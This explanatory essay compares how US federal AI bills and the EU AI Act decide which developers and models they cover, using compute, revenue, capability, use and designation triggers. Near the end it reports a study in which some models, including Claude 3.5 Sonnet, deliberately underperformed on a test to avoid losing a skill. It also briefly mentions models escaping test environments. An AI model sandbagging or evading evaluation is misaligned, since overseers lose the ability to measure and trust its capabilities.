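Four hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters. Each has trained one model above the compute line. The amounts are totals for the past 36 months. In the last calendar year alone, the startup earned $60 million in revenue, the market leader $3 billion and the conglomerate $20 billion.

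| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | State laws | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | None | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Startup | $80 million | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large |
| Market leader | $6 billion | $12 billion | Large | Large | Very large |
| Conglomerate | $60 billion | $300 million | Large | Large | Frontier developer |

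The July bill classifies the startup and the conglomerate better than the June draft does. The startup's spending shows that it is a serious frontier developer despite its small sales. The spending test also keeps the conglomerate from moving into a higher tier because of revenue from its other businesses.

A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. The research lab has no revenue, so it could spend $30 billion and stay in the lowest tier. Some commentators have credited the spending test with covering laboratories that spend heavily and earn little, but it covers the startup and not the research lab.

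One such company is Safe Superintelligence, which the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. It is not publicly known whether the company has trained a model above the line, but the July bill would not require it to register if it had.

The exemption is poorly aimed, because a lab with no customers uses its models mainly for its own work. The bill addresses the risks of internal use through quarterly reports, which only large developers must file. Of the four companies, only the research lab would become a large developer if the revenue condition were removed. The condition would also exempt some other developers, such as a nonprofit that spends $1 billion of donations on AI, but a nonprofit with that budget could probably afford an annual audit.

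The revenue condition also affects the top tier. A company with $4 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending would not need an IVO, even though it would have spent far more on AI than the market leader.

### What counts as revenue and spending

The research lab's exemption may depend on whether its bank interest counts as revenue, because the FRONTIER Act does not define "gross revenues". If the lab had another $2 billion in the bank at 4 percent, it would earn $80 million a year in interest. If that counts, the lab would pass the $50 million threshold in under eight months. The Small Business Administration includes interest in a company's receipts when deciding whether the company is small, but corporate accounts usually list interest separately from sales revenue. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence to the bill that says whether interest counts.

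The definition of spending is more careful. It covers amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how the company treats them in its accounts or tax returns. A developer therefore cannot stay below $1 billion by spreading the cost of its chips over several years. Three difficulties remain:

- Running a finished model for customers is not on the list. A company that uses the same data center for training and for customers would have to divide the cost, and the bill does not provide a method.
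- The spending need not have anything to do with frontier models. If the conglomerate had also spent $800 million on software for factory robots, it would reach the large tier because of the robots.
- A developer might receive computing as a gift from a cloud company or a government. It is unclear whether the developer has "paid or incurred" anything for computing that it got free.

The affiliate rule is meant to stop companies from splitting themselves up. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled in that way, or shares a controller. Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns an AI laboratory directly. A judge would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the rule's purpose. A more realistic gap is that the rule omits investors without control. A technology company could supply most of a laboratory's money and sell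 its models without controlling it, and none of the company's own revenue would count toward the laboratory's tier.

Outsiders would have trouble checking which tier a developer belongs in. Private companies rarely publish detailed accounts, and the bill leaves each developer to work out when it has entered a new tier. Commerce would keep a public list of large developers, but the list would omit companies just below the threshold, whose calculations most need checking.

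### Whom the exemptions protect

The sponsors present the tiers as protection for small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin of Florida says the bill focuses on a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". He says it does this by "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments".

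Franklin's description fits the upper tiers better than the bill as a whole, since the lowest tier has no spending test. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run that reaches the compute threshold costs about $140 million, so the threshold already excludes any company that cannot raise that much for one run. The startups he has in mind mostly build products on other companies' models, and the bill would not cover them even if it had no tiers.

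The tiers therefore mainly divide up a small group of well-funded developers. There is a reasonable argument for this, because audits don't get proportionally cheaper for smaller companies. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. A company that has just reached the large tier spends about $330 million a year on AI, so the audit would add 1.5 percent to that spending. For a company at the threshold of the top tier, it would add 0.15 percent. But even an extra 1.5 percent seems unlikely to put a company out of business.

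Much cheaper computing would strengthen the case for size tests. If a run of 10^26 operations cost $5 million, universities and ordinary startups could cross the compute threshold, and the tiers would exempt them from the frameworks and audits. But more developers could also build powerful models without spending $1 billion. The bill lets Commerce raise these thresholds, but an exemption based on size would still rest on the assumption that a developer with a small budget poses a small risk.

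### Trahan's revised bill

The dollar figures in the tiers above come from the July text of the FRONTIER Act and may change in the updated version. Trahan announced that version on November 19, 2026, and released a summary ahead of the full text, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the updated bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan has said the two are still talking.

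The most important change for smaller developers concerns state law. The July bill would have barred states from imposing duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The conglomerate must publish a safety framework under those laws. It would have lost that duty without gaining a federal one, and so would a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years.

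Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws. A company that falls below a federal tier could therefore still need a framework in California, New York or Illinois. These state laws reduce the harm from a badly placed federal threshold, at least when the company has more than $500 million in revenue. They do not help with the research lab, because they also use revenue to decide who must have a framework.

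## Which models would the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft cover?

Even a bill that covers a laboratory can impose few duties on it if the laboratory never sells its models, because many duties start only when a developer releases a model. Two proposals from early December 2026 differ on when testing should start. On December 2, Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy of Utah released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Members of Congress circulate discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so the definitions in the SAFE AI Act draft could still change.

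Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and that SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before the companies deployed them, whether to customers or to their own staff.

### What the sponsors have said about coverage

The sponsors' public statements describe the covered systems only in general terms. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of SAFE in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, referred to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" but gave no amount of compute, revenue or spending. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, begins with a promise of oversight of the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development.

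The table combines these phrases with Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills. "None given" means that these descriptions contain no such test, though the legislative text may well contain one.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' description of what it covers | "Most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development | "Frontier" labs and models |
| Compute figure | None given | None given |
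| Revenue or spending test | None given | None given |
| Capability test | None given | None given |
| Power to designate other models or developers | None given | None given |
| When the main check happens | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |
| Who assesses the model | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators |

The word "frontier" does not by itself imply a threshold of 10^26 operations, although most of the earlier federal bills use that figure. Obernolte and Trahan used the term "frontier developer" in both their June draft and their July bill, but a research lab with no revenue met the definition only in July.

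Schiff's phrase is even harder to apply. A leading video generator might be among the most advanced AI systems without being especially dangerous, while a small model built to design viruses might be dangerous without being advanced in any general sense. The law would cover both models if meeting one description were enough, but neither if a model had to meet both. The phrase comes from a press release and shouldn't be read as a legal test, but the bill's text has to specify whether one description is enough.

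A bill can define danger fairly precisely. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the incident must also involve help with certain weapons, serious harmful conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control. But the bill uses this definition to shape what developers must do, and relies on compute to decide which models it covers.

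In an earlier, broader statement, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that legislation should make this "a requirement of all companies". Taken literally, that would include even very small startups, but he probably meant large developers, since the passage is about the risks of frontier AI. The December announcement is narrower, but it does not specify which development counts as the most advanced.

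Jacobs described SAFE as "built to adapt as the technology changes". That could mean letting officials move a coverage threshold, add individual models by name, or only update the safety standards for developers the law already covers. Updating the standards alone would not address a dangerous model that fell outside the law's definition.

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, and they report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The executive branch can manage for a while without a general definition because officials can contact the handful of well-known companies they deal with. A statute, however, has to describe its targets well enough that a company unknown to officials can tell whether it needs approval.

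### A model that works inside the company first

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January. In February its researchers start using the model to write code and run experiments, and in August the company starts selling it.

If the law requires approval only before release, the company can use the model for six months before anyone outside has to assess it. Under SAFE, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the model would have to be tested before the researchers started using it in February.

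Much of the risk could arise in those six months. The model might have access to the company's code and computing clusters and take actions there that nobody intended. A thief could copy its parameters. The researchers might use it to build its successor. By August the company could have a stronger model running internally, so the model going through the approval process would be its second-best.

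The size of the threshold does not affect this gap. If the model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, it would be above a compute line of either 10^26 or 10^25, but the check would come six months earlier if it were moved from release to first internal use. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would come under the law if the line were lowered to 10^25, but not if the check were moved earlier and the line stayed at 10^26.

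A company can also avoid a release trigger by not releasing its model. If the company decided in August to keep the model for its own research, it would never need approval, however capable the model was. The research lab with no customers wouldn't need approval either, even under a bill with no revenue test.

The MONITOR Act may provide more oversight of internal use than its approval rule alone would. Schiff has called for monitors inside companies, and assessors with regular access could learn about a model long before its release. But Hashim and colleagues describe approval as a condition of release and report no separate check on internal use.

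SAFE's sponsors have not always been consistent about when testing must happen. Maloy said in November that companies should show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use". A model used by 200 employees is not ordinarily considered to be in wide use. The later description is stricter and would cover that model, because it calls for testing before internal deployment.

Even a rule that requires tests before internal deployment cannot prevent a model from escaping during those tests. Jacobs defended the bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Developers use test environments to find out what a model can do, often before giving it any real work. Preventing escapes from them would take security requirements that apply while the company is still training and evaluating the model.

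SAFE does seem to cover models still in development in at least one respect. It would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to specify and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include computing power and research staff. A limit on inputs is useless once a company has used them, so this power would have to apply during development.

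That limits which triggers could work. CAISI could not wait for a new model's test results before deciding whether the developer was covered, because training would be over by then. It would have to decide from information available in advance, such as the developer's planned compute or the abilities of its previous model. The trigger for testing before internal use could come somewhat later, since a trained model would already exist.

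### When does testing become use?

Coverage is harder to define if it starts before release. Release is a fairly clear event, although a law still has to specify whether it includes a trial with ten selected customers. S.5616 handled this by counting any access for someone outside the developer's custody as deployment. Internal deployment has no such boundary, because developers run a model constantly during training to check whether the training is working. A rule that forbade this until government testers had finished would stop developers from finding faults in their own systems.

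The law therefore has to distinguish testing a model from using it. Asking an unfinished model a thousand coding questions and grading the answers appears to be testing, while letting it rewrite the software that trains the next model appears to be use. The distinction is less clear if researchers grade the thousand answers and then keep the best hundred for their own software. A definition based on purpose would require somebody to decide why they ran the model. A definition based on access might be easier to apply. For example, the law could count a model as deployed once it was able to change any system outside its test environment.

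A law would also need to define when a model counts as new. A developer might update an internal model every week, and evaluators who had to fully test each version might never catch up. If only major versions needed tests, a company could make large changes through a series of small, untested updates.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar problem about proposals to pause *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve the process that produces further improvements. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and what would happen if the agent also ran experiments and picked the best results. Lorica is cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, but he finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate internal models before using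 them to develop successors. He questions who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough.

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the government would set the safety standards and do the testing, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could then regulate some of the activity Lorica describes without first deciding whether it counts as self-improvement. It would still have to define meaningful oversight, and it would be hard to decide whether a person who approves an agent's experiments in batches of 500 provides it.

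Placing evaluators inside companies would also help with enforcement. A model's release is public, but outsiders may not know when a company's staff have started using a model internally. Evaluators with access to the company's systems would be much more likely to notice. But they would be there only if the law already covered the company, so if it defined "developer" badly, the models that the testing rule was meant to find would also go unnoticed.

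### How much depends on being covered

Companies can usually sell a product unless someone has forbidden it. MONITOR would reverse that default, so a harmless model covered by mistake would have to wait for approval. SAFE could cause similar delays because testing comes before deployment, and its delays would affect the company's own research as well as its sales.

SAFE would also require covered developers to have a safety framework and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. A developer outside the definition would presumably have none of these federal duties, but it could still have duties in California, New York or Illinois because neither proposal overrides stronger state laws.

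The trigger may affect people who have never dealt with the developer. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, an AI agent told to clean up one firm's database might delete another firm's records. If the liability rule applies only to covered models, the second firm's claim under the Act would depend on how the law classified the model, which the firm could not have known and had no reason to ask about. The firm might still sue for negligence under ordinary law, but it would have to show that the developer had been careless.

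A single threshold would impose very different duties on two nearly identical developers if one fell just above it and the other just below. The FRONTIER Act spreads its duties across several tiers. Hashim and colleagues do not mention tiers in either the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act draft, and whether the bills have them matters almost as much as where the first threshold lies.

### Eighteen months is long enough for a number to go stale

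Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. With the 18 months counted from enactment, most measures in a law passed in June 2027 would take effect in December 2028.

There is a reasonable case for some delay. The government would have to hire evaluators and write standards, and a company could hardly have its models tested by staff who did not yet exist. But if the law contained a fixed compute figure, the models above and below it would change in the meantime. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.4-fold yearly growth in training compute implies an increase over 18 months of

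4.4^1.5 ≈ 9.2

A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations when the law passed might therefore train one with about 1.8 × 10^26 by the time the duties began, moving from well below a 10^26 threshold to well above it. The number of companies over the threshold at the time of the vote would be a poor estimate of the number covered when the duties began.

More efficient training would have the opposite effect, because capable models could be trained with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year. Developers could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations at enactment by using about 3.5 × 10^25 operations 18 months later, and the newer model would fall below the threshold. The same threshold could therefore cover more models than Congress expected while missing some that were just as capable as those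 Congress meant to cover.

A dollar threshold would also become outdated. A company with $100 million in annual revenue that tripled its sales each year would have annualized revenue of about $520 million after 18 months. A definition based on the most advanced models of the day would keep up better, but developers would have trouble applying it because they could not know about their competitors' unreleased models.

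The Secretary of Commerce's power under SAFE to issue emergency orders halting dangerous models would begin almost immediately. For most of the first 18 months, however, there would be no mandatory tests that could show which model to stop. The first warning might have to come from an accident, a report under state law or the developer itself.

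## Can a bill define coverage by what a model can do or what it is used for?

A trigger based on ability would not become outdated the way a fixed compute threshold does. A law covering models that can break into computer networks would still apply if developers learned to build those models with a tenth of the compute. Ability is also more directly related to harm than the amount of compute used in training. Once a model can carry out a cyberattack, harm requires only someone with access who wants to misuse it and a target with weak defenses.

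The difficulty is that somebody has to find out what the model can do before anyone knows whether the law applies.

### The circularity problem

If a bill required testing for every model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer would have to test its model for that ability to learn whether the bill applied. That is the same work the bill would require, so exempting models that lack the ability would save their developers almost no work.

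Such a bill would also reward developers for not testing their models. One of the four alternative triggers in the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), which Representative Beyer introduced in March 2026, covers a foundation model that shows "high levels of performance", or "could be easily modified" to show them, at tasks that might seriously endanger security, public health, civil rights or several other interests. A company that tests its model thoroughly and finds such performance has shown that the law applies to it, but if it had run no tests, it could honestly say that it knew of none. A developer would even have to try modifying its model to rule out that it "could be easily modified" in this way.

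A bill can avoid requiring a full evaluation just to find out whether a model needs one if it uses a simpler method to decide. That method could be a quick screening test, a set of test scores written into the statute, or an official's decision about a particular model.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

Compute can serve as the cheap first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, but so can a short exam. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed one for the European Commission's research service. They use *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with scored answers. A developer would work through them in order and stop as soon as the model did badly:

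1. Run MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. A model that scores below 65 percent needs no further testing.
2. Run GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each, and the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark called MATH. The cut-offs here are 40 and 45 percent.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks, which include programming tasks, and combine the results into one score.

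The percentages are illustrative. Most developers already run MMLU-Pro, and the proposal suggests avoiding any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days.

The combined score relies on a statistical regularity. Models that do well on one general benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a technique called principal component analysis can find the weighting that best separates strong models from weak ones. With four benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1, Hobbhahn and colleagues obtain:

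Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

HumanEval is a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the example of a borderline model, has a combined score of 0.99, so a model at or above that score would count as highly capable. A model that scores 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 on the four tests has a combined score of about 1.37, well over the threshold.

A specialized model can score below the threshold even if it excels in one subject. A model with scores of 0.66, 0.41, 0.46 and a perfect 1.00 in programming passes the first two steps, but its combined score is only about 0.84. The formula measures general ability because the EU's law is about the most advanced general-purpose models. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks would be of little use for judging biological capabilities. A federal bill concerned with cyberattacks or weapons would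 also need some screening tests in those subjects.

An exam of this kind would identify a capable model that an efficient developer had trained below the compute threshold. But a bill that also regulates security during training would still need an earlier trigger.

### Scores written into the statute

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit, published a complete model bill for members of Congress to borrow from, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. It used compute to decide who had to run benchmarks, and the benchmark results to decide who needed a permit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024) goes through the text clause by clause. The bill had four tiers:

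| Tier | Who was in it at first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Systems whose final training run used less than 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | Systems at or above 10^24 that met no higher test | Registration of the training plan; benchmark tests every month |
| High concern | Systems with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, holding the parameters and deployment |
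| Extremely high concern | A new agency would define this within 12 months | Deployment rules within 30 months |

If a medium-concern system reached 80 percent on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, its developer had to stop training and report to the agency. The system then counted as high-concern.

This design largely avoids the circularity. Developers know their operation count in advance, and the monthly tests are routine enough that developers can run them without first judging whether a model is dangerous. But the first threshold, 10^24 operations, was very low. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computing cost about $1.4 million, and Llama 3 70B and Claude 2 had both already passed it. Mowshowitz, who supports most of the bill's aims, thought the figure should have been higher. He also found it odd that developers had to give a system's final benchmark scores when registering a training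 plan.

An 80 percent threshold stays useful for longer on a harder exam. GPT-4 scored 86 percent on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, in March 2023, a year before the Center published its bill. On GPQA Diamond, the best models of early 2024 got about half the questions right, but OpenAI's o3 reached 88 percent in December 2024, eight months after the bill was published. A law that used MMLU would therefore have been out of date when it passed, and one that used GPQA Diamond might have been out of date before the agency had hired its staff.

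As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may fall below a fixed compute line, while more and more models will pass a fixed score. That wider coverage is appropriate if the drafters chose 80 percent because it marks a dangerous ability, since the law should cover every model that has it. But if they chose it only to identify the best models of 2024, the law will eventually require permits for ordinary models.

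Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark once the three best models scored within one percentage point of its maximum, and would review the whole set of benchmarks every six months. An agency could do this by regulation, but Congress almost certainly could not do it by statute, so the Center's bill directed the agency to review its high-concern thresholds every year.

A bill could cover models that are roughly as capable as those above the compute threshold, without naming a test. An early version of California's Senate Bill 1047 did this. According to *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, it covered a model that missed a benchmark threshold but was "of otherwise similar general capability". Such language lasts longer because it doesn't depend on a particular test, but developers have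 to guess what "similar" means. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that coverage criteria have to be clear and that a qualitative test with several parts would discourage innovation. California's legislature dropped the language from SB 1047, and the final bill relied on compute and cost.

The Center for AI Policy (2025) also changed course when it announced a successor bill in April 2025, describing the bill's scope mainly by developers' spending. The bill would exempt narrow AI with limited applications and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training.

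### Letting officials name a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the new panel first met in person on November 23.

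An annex to the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria the Commission must consider. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission must also consider benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. The remaining criteria concern the model's reach, including its number of individual users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

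Designation deals with the circularity by having the regulator, rather than the developer, assess the model first. Officials can read published scores, try the product and consult outside experts before deciding. They then notify the developer of their decision, so it doesn't have to guess whether it has duties. Designation would suit a case such as DeepSeek, whose models attracted attention because they performed so well for their reported cost.

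But the annex doesn't weight the criteria or specify how many a model must meet. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for "an overall assessment". A company with a fairly popular model and good benchmark scores would find it hard to predict the outcome. A power to name individual models would also risk favoritism. Mowshowitz raised the same worry about permits under the Center's bill, where officials could use their discretion to lock out newcomers or punish a company the government disliked. Written reasons and a right of appeal would help. In Europe, a designated provider can ask the Commission to reassess its model, though not for the first six months.

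These weaknesses matter less when designation only supplements a numerical threshold. Most developers could then use the threshold to tell whether they were covered, and officials would have to justify the few exceptions. If designation were the only trigger, even the largest companies would not know whether they were covered until officials notified them.

Officials also have to know that a model exists. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy and AI governance association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission therefore could not use this power on a model still in its developer's research department, even if it knew the model existed.

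### Triggers that depend on use

The argument for a use trigger is that the same software error can do more harm in one job than in another. A program that misidentifies a face while sorting vacation photos does little harm, but a similar error could lead police to arrest the wrong person. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar based the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S.3312) on a use trigger.

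As introduced, the bill had two main categories. A *high-impact* system was one developed specifically to make decisions with a significant effect on a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. A *critical-impact* system was one used, or intended for use, in decisions about criminal justice, the operation of critical infrastructure or the collection of biometric data without consent. Systems in both categories also had to pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. The version that reached the full Senate in December 2024 has section headings for transparency reports for high-impact systems, and for risk assessments and certification for critical-impact ones (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

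These categories cover many systems that a compute threshold would miss. A program that ranks job applicants might take a millionth of the computing that goes into a frontier model and still determine who gets an interview. But a general-purpose chatbot is not developed specifically for any of the listed decisions, so even the most capable model could fall outside both categories. If a bank built a loan-approval system on that model, the duties would apply to the loan system.

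A use trigger makes sense if the concern is unfair lending. It does not work for weapons or cyberattacks, because it depends on a system's intended purpose, and a chatbot's developer never intends it to help with a bioweapon. The potential for such misuse can be seen only in what the model can do.

H.R. 8094 measures use by popularity. It covers a foundation model that meets its capability trigger, has more than 10 million monthly users, has more than 10 million monthly downloads, or was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill requires disclosure rather than testing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules about what companies must publish, including their models' results on benchmarks for subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

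The number of users is a reasonable guide to how many people a faulty model could mislead, but a poor guide to how much damage a single user could do. A new model also has no users before commercial deployment, which is when the rules are supposed to improve transparency. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its release in 2022, so a successful product could cross a user threshold long before its developer had prepared the paperwork.

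The bill covers anyone who "provides use of or services from" a qualifying model, and it counts the 10 million users per model rather than per company. Read literally, it covers a two-person business that sells a recipe app built on a popular chatbot model. The drafters seem to have expected this, since the bill lets a company that builds on another covered model link to the original developer's disclosures and report only its own significant changes. Small businesses also get a three-month grace period without penalties.

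The text still contains language from an older draft. It lets the FTC update the number of "monthly output instances" in the first trigger, but that trigger now concerns dangerous abilities and contains no number. The error would probably do little harm, though it leaves the FTC with no clear power to adjust this trigger, the vaguest of the four.

Four hypothetical models show what each approach leaves out. The first three are foundation models.

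| Model | 10^26 line | S.3312 | H.R. 8094 | EU designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model: 3 × 10^26 operations, used only by its developer's staff | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed before it is marketed |
| Chatbot: 5 × 10^25 operations, 20 million monthly users | Missed | Missed | Covered | Not needed, since it exceeds the EU's own line |
| Hacking model: 10^24 operations, unusually good at finding software flaws, 5,000 users | Missed | Missed | Covered if its performance counts as "high" | Possible |
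| Hiring program: very little compute, ranks job applicants | Missed | Covered | Missed | Not available |

The research model has by far the most training compute, and only the compute threshold covers it. H.R. 8094 also has a compute trigger, but the bill applies only to companies that provide a model or its services, so a developer that uses its model only internally would not have to disclose anything. A capability trigger could in principle cover such a model if the law required testing before internal use and gave someone access to check.

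### A lower compute line for biology

Executive Order 14110 combined compute with subject matter by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or the amino acid chains that make up proteins. A developer knows what data it used, so it could tell whether a model was covered without first testing it.

Evo 2 is a useful test case. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, released this model in February 2025 to predict and generate DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of genetic code. The 6ND approximation gives:

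C = 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

Evo 2's training compute was 22 times the biological threshold but about 2% of the general one. A bill with a single threshold of 10^26 operations, such as S.5616, would not cover it. The biological threshold never applied to Evo 2 either, because a month before the model's release President Trump had revoked the executive order that set it.

Training compute for the smaller version of Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, works out to 1.0 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly at the threshold. The original Evo, from 2024, used roughly an eighth of that. In September 2025, researchers reported using models from both generations to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses pose no direct danger to people, but scientists were doing advanced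 design work with models on either side of 10^23, which suggests that the threshold is at best a rough boundary.

An operation count also cannot reflect what a developer leaves out of the training data. Arc trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, to make the model harder to misuse. A model of the same size trained on those genomes would have the same operation count and might be much more dangerous.

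The word "mainly" leaves another gap. If biological sequences made up 40 percent of a model's training data and scientific papers the rest, training it with 5 × 10^23 operations would cross neither threshold. A bill could fix this by counting only the operations spent on biological data. The model in this example would then be covered, because it would have used 2 × 10^23 operations on that data.

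### How far can a test score be trusted?

A capability trigger depends on how the capability is measured, and small changes in method can move a score across a threshold. In December 2023, Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 percent on MMLU when it worked through each question 32 times before settling on an answer, and 83.7 percent with a simpler method. A law with an 85 percent threshold would have covered the model under the first method but not the second. Chance also affects scores, and a score of 80 percent on a 200-question exam has a margin of error of about five and a half points in either direction.

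The usual answer is to standardize the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify how to ask the questions, and for most exams they average three runs. This makes scores comparable, which is enough for ranking models, but it does not show the most a determined user could get out of one. For tasks in which a model works as an agent, they deliberately use reasonable tools rather than the best available. A screening test built this way should probably have a low cut-off, with intensive testing reserved for models that score above it.

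Developers might also try to score badly. The same proposal would forbid them to train on the test questions, and the regulator's result would prevail if officials got a substantially better score using the developer's stated method. The proposal also relies on developers' concern for their reputation, since customers notice weak scores. That is persuasive for tests of mathematics and programming, but much less so for a test of help with biological weapons, where a low score would not reduce a company's sales and may even be good publicity.

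A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic exam, along with documents stating that a score above 50 percent would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately did worse. The setup was artificial, but it closely resembles a capability trigger, which also has a published threshold and unwelcome consequences for any model that exceeds it.

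Testers can keep questions secret, make a test look like ordinary work, or give the model extra training to draw out abilities the test would otherwise miss. They can also compare the model's score with its training compute. If a model took 10^26 operations to train but performs like one that took 10^24, the gap warrants investigation. Compute figures are therefore worth collecting even under a law whose main trigger is capability. None of these methods guarantees that a test will reveal everything a model can do.

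Like the numbers, the terms a bill would use are unsettled. A bill might cover models that pose a "severe risk", but there is no agreed point at which a risk becomes severe. Companies' own policies offer limited help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve developers' frameworks a median score of about 18 percent and found commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in industry proposals for legislation, noting that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation specified the override of state law in far more detail than its measurement methods or threshold definitions.

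The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) sees a benefit in settling such terms, because defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. That is a fair argument against leaving the terms vague. But even if legislators agreed on a clear definition, a developer would still need to measure its model against it.

### What to test, and whom

Much of this trouble comes from using one definition of catastrophic risk to decide both which developers' models the law covers and what an assessor looks for in them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses its definition only to guide the assessor, and bases coverage on compute, revenue and spending. The definition still matters once a very large developer is covered, because an independent verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce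 within 72 hours for a possible emergency order, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

California and New York also use compute to decide who is covered. Their definitions of catastrophic risk are identical, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The definitions include a model's expert-level assistance with certain weapons, but exclude information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. An assessor can apply that exclusion by comparing the model's answers with textbooks and websites. The exclusion would be nearly unworkable as a coverage trigger, because every developer would have to make that comparison to learn whether it had any duties.

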